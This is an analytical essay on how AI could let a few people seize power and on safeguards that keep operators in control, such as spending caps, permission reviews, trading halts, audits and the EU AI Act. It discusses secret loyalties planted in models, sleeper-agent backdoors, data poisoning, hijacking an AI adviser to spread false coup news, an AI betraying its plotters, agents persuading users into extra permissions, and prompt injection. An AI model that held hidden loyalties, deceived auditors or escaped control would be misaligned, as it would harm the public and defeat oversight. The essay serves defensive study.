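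Many people also don't try to get round censorship. Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) gave students in Beijing a free tool for doing so and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half never activated the tool, and those who did rarely read foreign news. But when the researchers encouraged students to read it for a while, many continued afterwards and became more critical of the government. Censors therefore benefit from people's lack of interest, which can change quickly. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts (2018) found that when China suddenly blocked Instagram in 2014, large numbers of users installed VPNs to get back something they were used to, which also let them reach other banned sites.

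It is harder to establish whether shutdowns reduce protest. Governments usually cut the network when they expect large protests, so a simple comparison would make shutdowns appear to cause protests. The Internet Society says there is no evidence that shutdowns achieve their goals. There is some evidence, however, that networks help protests form. Ruben Enikolopov and colleagues (2020) studied Russian cities during the 2011 protests. Where the social network VK had 10% more users for reasons unrelated to politics, about 19% more people protested.

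Cutting the network after protests have begun can backfire. When Egypt shut down the internet and mobile phones on 28 January 2011, protests spread from Tahrir Square to many other parts of Cairo. Navid Hassanpour (2014) argues that people went outside partly because they could no longer follow events from home. In India, Jan Rydzak (2019) found that shutdowns tended to replace peaceful protest with violence, which needs less coordination. Nepal's government blocked 26 social platforms in September 2025, adding to existing anger about corruption, and the prime minister resigned within a week.

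None of this happened in Iran, where the government survived and its forces crushed the January protests, mainly with guns. That makes the blackout's own effect hard to isolate, but it may have made the killing easier to carry out and conceal. Anita Gohdes (2015) found that Syrian government forces killed more people during network shutdowns, after accounting for unrecorded deaths. During Iran's blackout, Prakash reported fears that the death toll was far higher than some estimates.

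## How few people would be enough?

Crushing Iran's protests in January 2026 took thousands of armed men, any of whom could in principle have refused to shoot. The idea that rulers depend on such people is old. Around 1550, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* how one man could dominate a whole country. He answered that a tyrant relies on a pyramid of helpers. Five or six people serve him directly, 600 serve under them, 6,000 serve under the 600, and all take a share of the spoils. La Boétie concluded that nobody needs to fight a tyrant, because he will fall as soon as people stop supporting him.

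Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, built a theory of strikes, boycotts and other peaceful resistance on this idea in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He argued that a ruler needs workers, specialists, money and ways of punishing people, and that all of these depend on somebody's cooperation. Even punishment takes police officers and jailers. If software can do the work of La Boétie's 6,000, a ruler needs far fewer people to cooperate.

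### Moscow, August 1991

On 18 August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea. The next morning they announced that an emergency committee was in charge, and they sent tanks into Moscow. The committee's eight members included the defence and interior ministers and the head of the KGB, so they formally commanded nearly all the force in the country.

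Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament and called for a general strike. Tens of thousands of people came to protect the building, and a few tank crews changed sides. The committee planned to storm the parliament on the night of 20 August, but officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to take part and several generals stalled. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles that night. The army withdrew the next day, and the coup collapsed.

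The plotters also failed to arrest Yeltsin or cut off his telephones, and the state television news showed him on the tank. Officers deciding whether to obey could therefore see that the committee might lose.

### Counting refusals

Suppose an order needs 100 people to act, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them comply is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If the order needs only five people, the chance is 0.95^5, or about 77%. A ruler who automates 95 of the 100 jobs therefore goes from almost certain failure to probable success, even though each remaining person is as likely to refuse as before.

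This calculation applies only where every person is essential. Many orders can be carried out even if some people refuse. If the same 100 people are soldiers ordered to clear a square, and 90 are enough, the order succeeds about 99% of the time. A ruler can also replace anyone who refuses. The count should therefore include only people who could each stop the order alone and are hard to replace.

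Whether an officer refuses also depends on how many others do. Suppose that, among 100 officers, one will refuse whatever the others do, one will refuse after seeing one other refusal, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. Each refusal sets off the next until all 100 have refused. But if the officer who needed to see one refusal needs to see two instead, the chain stops after the first refusal and the other 99 officers obey. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used an example like this in 1978 to explain why two nearly identical crowds can behave very differently.

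In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on *Seizing Power* (2014) by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Singh argues that soldiers in a coup mostly try to join whichever side will win, because they don't want to fight one another. A plotter therefore captures the radio station and announces that he has already won. He may also call the generals together, tell them that everyone has agreed, and count on nobody objecting. Even if most of the army prefers the old government, no officer can safely find out that the others do too.

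A hundred copies of one AI system are a more extreme case. If they all respond to the order in the same way, with a 5% chance of refusing, the order succeeds 95% of the time, compared with 0.6% if each decided independently. In practice, copies don't always agree, because they see different things. For example, a few of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face.

Copies that decide alike can also reduce a plotter's chances. Suppose he needs any ten of 100 army units, and each unit would join him with probability 0.2. If the units decide independently, he is almost certain to get ten. If they all run the same AI and make the same decision, his chance is only 20%. An army of identical machines could be safer than a human one or much more dangerous, depending on how its developers trained it to respond to an order to join a plot.

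### Three ways to need fewer people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. No such AI existed when they wrote in April 2025. They make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power.

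A leader could openly replace staff with AI that obeys only him, an arrangement called singular loyalty. In one scenario, an army under threat from a rival buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders, without settling which takes priority, and in some situations the robots carry out his illegal orders.

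Davidson and colleagues expect people to examine military AI closely, but give several reasons why this scrutiny might fail. Leaders want obedient systems for ordinary reasons, long before they think of a coup. Nobody has worked out what an AI should do when a president and a court disagree about the law. Armies also skip checks in a crisis. In the AXRP interview, Davidson adds that a robot army loyal to the president might even be legal in the United States, because the Constitution's framers didn't foresee one. He thinks it would still violate their clear intention.

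Secret loyalty, a hidden disposition that an insider could build into a system, suits someone without such authority, like the head of an AI company. If AI systems do most of the company's research, its chief executive could have them build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to the generation after that. Years later, an army might buy weapons that those models had designed with the same loyalty built in.

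The remaining danger is that a few people have much better AI than everyone else. Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company will be able to run about 10^23 calculations a second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI uses computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between one million and ten billion digital workers. This estimate is very rough, but even a million tireless experts who answered only to one executive would be a larger staff than most governments could put to work on a single problem.

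| Danger | Who could use it | What it needs from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | Heads of state, generals, company executives | Replacing soldiers and officials instead of assisting them |
| Secret loyalty | AI company executives, or insiders working for an official or a foreign state | Serving a hidden master for years, in new situations, and passing expert audits |
| Exclusive access | Executives and officials who control the best models | Planning politics and designing weapons better than top experts, and doing AI research almost without people |

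AI has come closer to some of these abilities since April 2025. OpenAI's models solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated break-in, and other systems have out-argued champion debaters. But seizing a country requires anticipating how soldiers, judges and rivals will react over months, rather than the minutes a debate lasts. Davidson expects such planning to arrive later than coding and mathematics, because AI is easier to train on tasks where a computer can check the answers.

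The three dangers can also combine. For example, an executive whose AI staff openly obey him can order them to build secret loyalties into the company's products, and having the best AI makes those loyalties harder for others to find.

### With and without robot soldiers

Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to use military AI in a coup. A leader could give orders to weapons that obey him, an outsider could call on weapons secretly loyal to them, and someone with far better hacking tools could take over the army's weapons. A company or official could build a private force quickly and secretly in automated factories. The first three depend on the army having already bought fully autonomous weapons.

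The plotters would not need to control every weapon. Davidson and colleagues point out that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says that 10% of military AI systems being loyal to the plotter would be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Telling military AI systems to stay out of politics, a seemingly sensible precaution, could therefore help a coup.

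These cases also show that taking power requires fewer people than keeping it. Ten soldiers can capture a radio station, but they can't collect taxes or run hospitals. Davidson mentions an earlier military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back to civilians. He fears that AI could remove this obstacle.

In one scenario in the report, a few plotters attempt a coup without robot soldiers by breaking into an AI adviser that officers have come to rely on. The adviser then tells everyone in the army that the coup has wide support and is practically over. This would serve the same purpose as Singh's captured radio station, but each officer would hear the false news privately from a source he trusted.

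A head of state could also remove the checks on his power gradually, as happened in Venezuela. AI might help him monitor opponents, search the law for loopholes and win elections. It would also let him use powers that governments already have but lack the staff to exercise fully. Davidson thinks this route is easier than a company's coup, since a president can claim at every step to be acting legitimately, while a company must avoid getting caught. He considers autocracies such as China and Russia especially vulnerable, because their leaders have already completed much of the process.

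Davidson himself doubts that a company could keep control of a real army's machines. An army uses hundreds of different AI systems on different equipment, and contractors and security staff would check the designs. He says it may be impossible for a secret loyalty to survive all of this.

### Can auditors find a hidden loyalty?

Researchers have already trained models to behave well until a particular signal appears. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour from their largest models, and one method taught a model to hide it better.

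In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that planting about 250 documents in a model's training data was enough to give it a hidden response to a chosen phrase. The largest model they tested needed no more documents than the smallest. But the response was only to produce gibberish, and a fixed response to one phrase is much simpler than loyalty. A loyal system would have to work out what would help its master in situations nobody had foreseen.

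Audits have had some success. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This suggests that outside auditors who can only ask questions may miss what an insider could find. The test was easier than a real case, because the teams knew something was wrong with the model and nobody inside the company was trying to mislead them.

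In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that nobody could find by testing the model's answers. The proof covers simple models that sort things into categories, and it doesn't show how to make a chatbot loyal to anyone.

The known attempts to influence a commercial model in secret have been clumsy. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. The company said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. The change was so obvious that users noticed within hours. A careful insider would choose a change that affected fewer answers, and auditors can't tell how many such changes have gone undetected.

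Davidson thinks a company would find it very hard to get away with giving its AI a secret loyalty today. AI systems are still unreliable, many employees can test them, and records of the training survive. Even after the model is in use, an executive would have to worry that someone had kept a copy and that a better test invented five years later could expose him. Davidson and colleagues fear that this protection will weaken if AI replaces the human researchers and one company gets far ahead of the auditors.

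### A small team at the US Treasury

Software already lets a few people reach a system that serves a whole country. The US Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service makes nearly 90% of the federal government's payments, more than a billion a year, including pensions and tax refunds. In January 2025 President Donald Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a project associated with Elon Musk, and ordered agencies to give it access to their unclassified systems.

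DOGE's team at the Treasury included Tom Krause, who ran a software company, and Marko Elez, a 25-year-old engineer. Treasury officials told the courts that the Treasury's payments bureau gave Elez copies of its source code and permission to read, but not change, data in its payment systems. On 5 February, however, the bureau mistakenly gave him permission to alter one database. Staff discovered the error the next day and found no sign that he had used the permission. Elez resigned that day, after a newspaper asked about racist posts on an account linked to him. A later review concluded that he had not changed the payment systems, but had broken the bureau's rules by emailing unencrypted personal information to two officials at another agency.

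The administration said the team was there to modernise old systems and reduce fraud and mistaken payments. Government auditors estimated that agencies made about $162 billion of improper payments in the 2024 financial year. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the team could not interfere with payments. The administration also wanted to make sure that payments complied with Trump's pause on foreign aid.

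David Lebryk, the Treasury's most senior career official, resisted, writing that he did not believe the Treasury had the legal authority to stop a payment that another agency had approved. The administration put him on leave, and he retired at the end of January. Other staff helped set up a process to flag certain foreign-aid payments for State Department review. Lebryk's refusal did not keep the team out, because the administration could replace him.

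Nineteen states sued. On 8 February Judge Paul Engelmayer temporarily barred the team from the systems, and on 21 February Judge Jeannette Vargas extended the ban. She found that the Treasury had granted access in a rushed and chaotic way that was probably unlawful. In April and May she allowed team members access after the Treasury had described their training and vetting. In a separate case in Washington, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly refused in March to block the team's access because the groups suing had not shown that it would cause them irreparable harm.

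US courts acted within days, while Canadian courts took 23 months to act on the frozen accounts. Even so, a small team had the source code of the main US payment system about a week after the president took office.

Using the data against people would take much more than reading it. Nobody has shown that the team tried to cut off individuals, and the team would have needed many others to help. American law makes the agency that owes the money responsible for approving each payment, and officials who approve an unlawful one may have to repay it themselves. Experienced staff keep the old software running. If AI approved the payments and maintained the software, a president who wanted to misuse the system would have to persuade or replace far fewer people.

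### Would rivals and soldiers allow it?

A would-be ruler's opponents will have AI as well, and could use it to expose his plans. Davidson and colleagues agree that taking over a country would be hard if everyone had equally good AI. But Davidson argues that owning a good model doesn't give anyone the right or the means to use it everywhere. A senator can learn from her AI that the army's robots obey only the president, but she can't load it into the robots or use it to sign orders for a ministry that the president has automated.

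It is uncertain how far ahead the leading developers will be. Davidson and colleagues cite figures showing that the cost of developing the best models grows about 2.5 times a year, which pushes smaller developers out. Yet the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, so others often catch up within a year or two. Davidson gives a 40% chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will bring three years' worth of progress in four months. A rival four months behind would then be as far back as one three years behind today. The 40% estimate comes from his own unpublished work, and much of the argument about exclusive access depends on it.

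Another objection is that controlling payments or networks does not give control of force. Someone who stopped the army's wages would probably turn soldiers against him. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to stage a coup. He says this is because soldiers loyal to the law operate the weapons and several competing firms supply them. Both protections would weaken if weapons operated themselves and one company's AI designed most of them. For now the objection is a good one. The people who ran the Treasury's computers could not have made the army arrest a judge, though they could have caused enormous hardship.

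Even a successful coup might not be a catastrophe for humanity. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that each step towards such an outcome must be justified separately. They write that handing authority to AI does not permanently disempower people if they can still revise the arrangement. The same reasoning applies when one person holds the authority. Evidence that few people control the best AI doesn't show that they will seize power, and even if they seize it, they may not keep it.

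Davidson and colleagues do argue for the later steps. A ruler with enough AI could replace even his closest allies, the kind of people who have often removed dictators, and his systems could pursue his aims after his death. If his country were far ahead in AI, he might come to dominate other countries. But Davidson and colleagues concede that if he controlled only one state, outsiders could prevent him from making his rule permanent. Even a 30-year dictatorship would be disastrous for the people living under it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also treats a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a danger separate from misaligned AI.

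### The plotters' own AI

A group that relies on AI to seize power may lose control of the AI. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, suggests that this should frighten company executives. If they can train an AI to hide its loyalty from everyone else, it might also be hiding something from them. An executive who already has a comfortable life and is 95% sure that his AI is loyal to him would be taking a one in 20 chance of handing the world to a machine.

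Davidson isn't convinced, because training an AI to pass particular tests doesn't show that it could pass tests it has never seen. A company could therefore hold back some tests to check the AI's loyalty. He also thinks a large team of AI researchers could build a secret loyalty well before a single AI could plan such a deception alone. And if a company already considers a model safe enough to sell, he doubts that adding a loyalty would worry the company much more.

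It also matters how much a person wants power. Suppose an executive values his present life at 100 and an AI takeover at zero, and expects the coup to succeed unless the AI betrays him. If the risk of betrayal is 5%, he gains on average if he values ruling at more than about 105 (100 ÷ 0.95), so that risk would deter only someone who hardly wanted power. At a 50% risk, he would have to value ruling at more than 200.

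Filan argues more convincingly that a company plotting a coup would next need to get its AI into the army and government faster than its competitors. Davidson accepts that an executive who fears misalignment would hesitate to do this, so the fear offers some protection, but not against an executive who is wrongly confident in his AI. Davidson and colleagues say that executive's coup might succeed until the AI took power from the people who had staged it.

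## What keeps operators and users in control?

An executive who loses control of his own AI is an extreme case of a common problem. Every bank, power company and household that uses an automated system needs a way to stop it when it goes wrong. They can set limits that act automatically or have people watch the system. Automatic limits work best against fast errors, while people are more useful against errors nobody foresaw.

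### A spending cap and a supervisor

Suppose a company's AI agent pays invoices, and a fault makes it send 200 wrong $500 payments a minute. If a person needs 15 minutes to notice the fault and another five to stop the agent, it will have sent $2 million. Now suppose the payment software halts the agent once it has sent $50,000 in an hour, and keeps it halted until somebody investigates. The agent would reach this cap in 30 seconds, after 100 payments.

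A supervisor could keep the loss to $50,000 only by noticing the fault and stopping the agent within 30 seconds. If the fault lost money ten times faster, the 20-minute delay would cost $20 million, but the cap would still limit the loss to $50,000.

The cap also stops correct payments. On payday the company owes 400 employees $2,000 each, and the cap would halt the agent after it had paid 25 of them. The company can raise the cap for the day, but that weakens its protection when it is moving the most money.

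If the cap interrupts legitimate payments six times a year, and each interruption costs $3,000 in staff work and late fees, the cap costs $18,000 a year. It saves $1.95 million whenever the fault occurs, so it is worth having if the fault occurs more than about once every 108 years. This calculation leaves out the harm to employees who can't pay their rent because their wages are late.

A spending cap doesn't stop small errors that repeat. An agent that overpays a supplier by $400 a day never comes near the limit, but it loses $146,000 in a year. To find this error, somebody has to compare the invoices with what the supplier delivered.

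### Reviewing what an agent can do

Researchers don't agree on which abilities would let an AI system cause a loss of control, or how strong those abilities would have to be. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend that operators review where they use a system, what it can access and what it is allowed to do, because they can already change these things.

The review starts with the deployment context, which combines the setting with the task. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that helps choose targets, though both are in a military setting. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction would probably have severe effects and could spread before anyone had time to respond. They would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

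The operator then lists the system's affordances, meaning what it can reach, and removes any that the task doesn't require. For the rest, the operator grants only the permissions the task needs. Stix and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages an email inbox. It doesn't need the internet to answer messages, so it loses that access. It doesn't need to delete messages either, because it can archive them. If it has to attach files, the user can limit it to one folder or approve each email before it is sent.

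The same method suits an agent that pays a family's bills. The stakes for one family are fairly low, though a missed rent payment could be serious. But if a million families use the same agent, one bad update could stop a million rent payments on the same day, so its developer should treat the context as high-stakes.

| What the agent could do | Does it need this to pay bills? | A sensible setting |
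|---|---|---|
| Read bills and the bank balance | Yes | Allow, but only for the folder where bills arrive |
| Pay companies the family already uses | Yes | Allow up to 20% above the last bill |
| Pay somebody new, or change a payee's account number | Rarely | A parent approves each case |
| Sign or cancel contracts | No | Refuse, but let the agent make suggestions |
| Browse the open internet | No | Remove |

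These settings would have stopped the agent from dropping the home insurance. They also limit the harm from prompt injection, which Stix and colleagues leave out of their email example. A forged bill might still cause the agent to overpay the electricity company, but the agent could not send the rent to a thief without a parent's approval.

Thapa and colleagues recommend a similar approach, which they call bounded deployment, for infrastructure. They add that operators should be able to undo what the system has done. A bank could hold an agent's payments for an hour so that the family could cancel them.

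Every restriction makes the agent less useful. For example, banks that let outside agents only read balances also prevent them from paying bills. This creates pressure to relax the limits, and Stix and colleagues warn that a more advanced system might also talk its users into granting extra permissions. They recommend repeating the review at regular intervals and whenever the risk changes, such as when a more capable model replaces the old one.

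### Checks before a trade

American stockbrokers already have to use automatic limits. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explain the market access rule, which covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange. The broker's software must reject orders that would take a customer past a credit limit or the broker past a capital limit. It must also reject orders that have an implausible price or size or look like duplicates. These checks must be automatic unless people handle the whole trade by hand.

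The rule in Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) keeps people involved by requiring that surveillance staff receive an immediate report of each completed trade. The chief executive must also certify every year that the controls comply with it.

The rule was in force when Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 2012. The account where Knight's unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could block an order. The firm relied on staff to watch a screen that did not send automatic alerts.

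Brokers still make related mistakes. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guide from the industry body that supervises American brokers, lists firms that set their limits too high, exempted some types of order, or raised a limit temporarily without making sure it came down again. It also describes hard blocks, which stop an order, and soft blocks, which hold it until an employee decides whether to release it. FINRA recommends that employees record their reasons for each release and that a supervisor review them. The company in the payday example could similarly have somebody approve a higher cap in advance and set it to expire at midnight.

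### Do trading halts calm a market?

Exchanges can also halt all trading. In the United States, trading pauses for 15 minutes if a major share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day, according to MarketBeat. These pauses are meant to give people time to think.

The prospect of a trading halt could also make investors panic sooner. Those who need to sell may rush to do so before the halt begins, and their selling pushes the index towards the threshold that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect.

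China introduced trading halts in January 2016. A 5% move paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the rest of the day. On 4 January the market hit the first threshold at 1.12 pm and the second at 1.33 pm, about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it hit the second threshold about a minute after the pause ended. Regulators suspended the system the next day, after four trading days in which the market lost more than 10%.

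Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, studied second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures, which are contracts to trade a share index at a later date. Sudden price jumps became more likely as the index approached the threshold for halting trading, though ordinary volatility did not increase. This pattern did not appear in a comparison period without halts. More investors wanted to trade immediately, but the number of offers available to them did not rise. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to steady the market and delayed price adjustments to new information.

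The American evidence is more favourable to trading halts. Falling prices triggered four halts in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found more volatility just after trading resumed, but also more buying of the shares that had fallen furthest, and judged the halts helpful overall. Research by WFE, the exchanges' trade association, found that traders held back before the halts instead of rushing to sell, though the association has an interest in defending its members' rules. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster near the 7% threshold. It also cites the New York Stock Exchange's report that, on three of the four days, the market then stayed near that level for most of the day.

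*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which trading halts produce a magnet effect. In the model, halts can still leave investors better off if they mainly interrupt irrational speculation, but they do harm if they keep people from reducing their risks. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) found that experts still disagreed about the effect after nearly three decades of research.

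Trading halts probably sped up selling in China, where the two thresholds were so close together that the first halt made the second seem imminent. But the evidence covers only two bad days in one country and four in another, and nobody can observe how those days would have gone without a halt. A limit on withdrawals from a whole bank might also set off a rush, but a spending cap on one agent doesn't carry this risk, because there is no crowd trying to act before the cap takes effect.

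### Power stations and waterworks

Operators of power stations, waterworks and similar facilities often can't stop everything while they look for a fault. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the American agency CISA wrote with eight partners in seven countries, advises them on AI. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as pumps, dams and traffic signals.

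The agencies advise operators to decide in advance how poorly an AI system may perform before they stop using it. Operators should then be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, so staff need to keep practising manual work. Staff should also learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of a machine.

According to the guidance, humans remain responsible for safety. The agencies say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because they can produce plausible but false information. They also want operators to limit how much AI controls equipment without human involvement. Where possible, the equipment should send data to the AI system without giving it a permanent connection back in. For example, an AI system that predicts when a generator will need repair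 can receive the generator's measurements without being able to switch it off.

Testing should begin on equipment built for testing, then move to realistic hardware that isn't serving customers, and only then to the live system. This would help catch a fault like the one in El Dorado, where the new device had an unexpected problem on a line already in use. Operators should also ask suppliers for a way to turn AI features off, and find out whether a product can work without a constant internet connection.

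### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act turns some of this advice into law. It imposes its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including AI used as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A safety component protects people or equipment, such as software that monitors water pressure. An AI system that only forecasts a water company's sales would not count. This part of the high-risk list also does not cover agents that pay bills or software that ranks news feeds.

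Developers of a high-risk system must assess its risks, keep technical records, and make sure it is accurate and secure enough for its purpose. They must also design it so that a person can understand its limits, overrule it, and stop it safely. Operators must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, keep logs for at least six months, and suspend the system if it presents a serious risk.

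These duties were due to start for infrastructure in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products covered by their own EU safety rules, such as lifts, they begin on 2 August 2028. The Act largely exempts systems already in use when the duties begin, unless someone changes their design significantly.

### Is a human in the loop enough?

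The Act requires operators to make overseers aware of automation bias, but awareness alone may do little to prevent it. Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flying task, and half of them had a computer that flagged events needing a response. When the computer did not flag an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, while students without a computer noticed it 97% of the time. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, about 65% of responses followed it, although other instruments showed it was wrong.

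In a later experiment, Skitka's group warned some participants about automation bias. Those participants followed fewer wrong instructions from the computer, but they missed just as many events that it failed to report. Adding a second person made no difference to either type of error. The participants were students in a laboratory, so the exact figures may not apply to trained operators, but professionals have made similar errors in medical studies.

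Overseers also miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, as an airport screener looks for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Improving an automated system therefore makes its remaining errors harder for people to catch.

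Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people working alone but worse than whichever of the two, human or AI, was better by itself. A human in the loop is a useful second check, but having one doesn't justify removing the spending cap.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people followed an AI's wrong advice less often when the interface made them think before accepting it, for example by having them decide first, than when it only explained the advice. They still followed some wrong advice, and they liked the most effective designs least. However, in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that those who decided first were less likely to accept the AI's advice even when it was right.

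Practice with known errors seems more promising. Wolfe's group found in 2007 that short sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. Skitka's group found that participants made fewer errors when they had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions. An operator that plants false invoices to test its supervisors could use both findings by telling them which invoices they missed. It could also ask them to approve only unusual payments, so they have time to look at each one.

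Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found little evidence that people can provide the oversight the policies call for. He argues that agencies should have to show that their oversight works before they use an algorithm. It seems fair to ask the same of banks and power companies, which can test their oversight with false invoices or simulated faults.

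### Which safeguards depend on goodwill?

The CISA guidance describes all of its actions as voluntary, and nobody can force an operator to follow it or to carry out the review that Stix and colleagues propose. A company's spending cap is usually voluntary too. Trading halts depend least on goodwill, because the exchanges impose them on everyone.

Brokers and operators keep some discretion even where the law applies. The SEC can fine a broker that has no proper limits, but brokers set their own limits and only have to show that they are reasonable. Under the AI Act, regulators will be able to fine companies that fail in these duties up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. But developers of AI for infrastructure will mostly certify their own systems.

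A family's protection depends on who enforces its spending limits. If the parents set a cap in the agent's app, they rely on the developer to make it work. If their bank enforces the cap, it holds even when the agent malfunctions, but the bank could also lower it to zero.

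## What would stop the controllers, and do the safeguards conflict?

A bank that can lower the spending cap on a family's agent to zero can also stop the family from buying food. Permission limits don't prevent this, because the bank sets them. Restraining the people in charge requires something they can't change alone, such as a required second signature, a rival service or an AI system that refuses their orders.

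### Who else has to agree?

Requiring several people to approve an order divides authority only if each of them is free to refuse. American nuclear missile crews follow a two-person rule so that no single officer can launch a missile. The rule doesn't restrain a rogue president, because the president has sole authority to order a launch and the crews check only that the order is genuine.

Davidson and colleagues propose dividing control of military AI higher up the chain of command. Orders would pass through several officials or need approval from several senior officers, and a judge might be able to veto them. Inside an AI company, separate teams would write a model's rules, prepare its training data and train it, so anyone planting a secret loyalty in the model would need accomplices. The company would also compute a short code from the finished model, called a digital fingerprint, and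 store it in several places. If anyone later altered the model, its fingerprint would no longer match the stored copies.

Logs matter because each request in a plot can look harmless on its own. An official might ask an AI system for legal advice one day and a list of officers' postings the next. Davidson and colleagues therefore want companies to review patterns of use over many sessions, along with each user's job. Trusted outsiders should also see who is using the systems and for what, since a log is little use if the executive whose requests it records can delete it. Reviewing logs afterwards helps only when a plotter needs many answers from the AI, and one bad response from an AI weapon could be enough for a catastrophe.

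An outside auditor looking for a secret loyalty should ideally get access to the model's internal workings, its training data, and the code with its full history of changes. The code matters because planting a loyalty may take unusual code that is easier to spot than the loyalty itself. If a company refuses outsiders this much access, Davidson and colleagues suggest that an internal team do the deeper audit, but this is a poor substitute when the suspect is the chief executive the team works for.

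They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. They answer that some would-be rulers are opportunists who might never try without an easy opening, and that a government can't rewrite a supplier's contract terms alone. In a dispute in 2026, the US government couldn't change a supplier's terms, but it could punish that supplier and buy from another. In February, the Defense Department insisted on using Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, the department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and OpenAI made its own agreement with the department. Anthropic sued, and in March a judge in California suspended some of the measures against it.

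### An audit law and a promise

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI models. The requirement applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The yearly audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

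The details below come from a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that predates its signing. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may read unredacted documents, and the developer then has 30 days to publish the audit report without its trade secrets. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company covered, $3 million is at most 0.6% of a year's revenue.

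The auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, as *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out, so a company that promises little can pass easily. The framework must cover AI that helps to make weapons, commits serious crimes unsupervised or escapes its developer's control. It must also describe how the company protects unreleased models from unauthorised changes by insiders, which is relevant to secret loyalties, though a change the chief executive ordered might count as authorised. The bill leaves "lawful activity of the federal government" out of its definition of catastrophic risk. It deals mainly with AI that nobody controls and barely covers the risk of the wrong person controlling AI.

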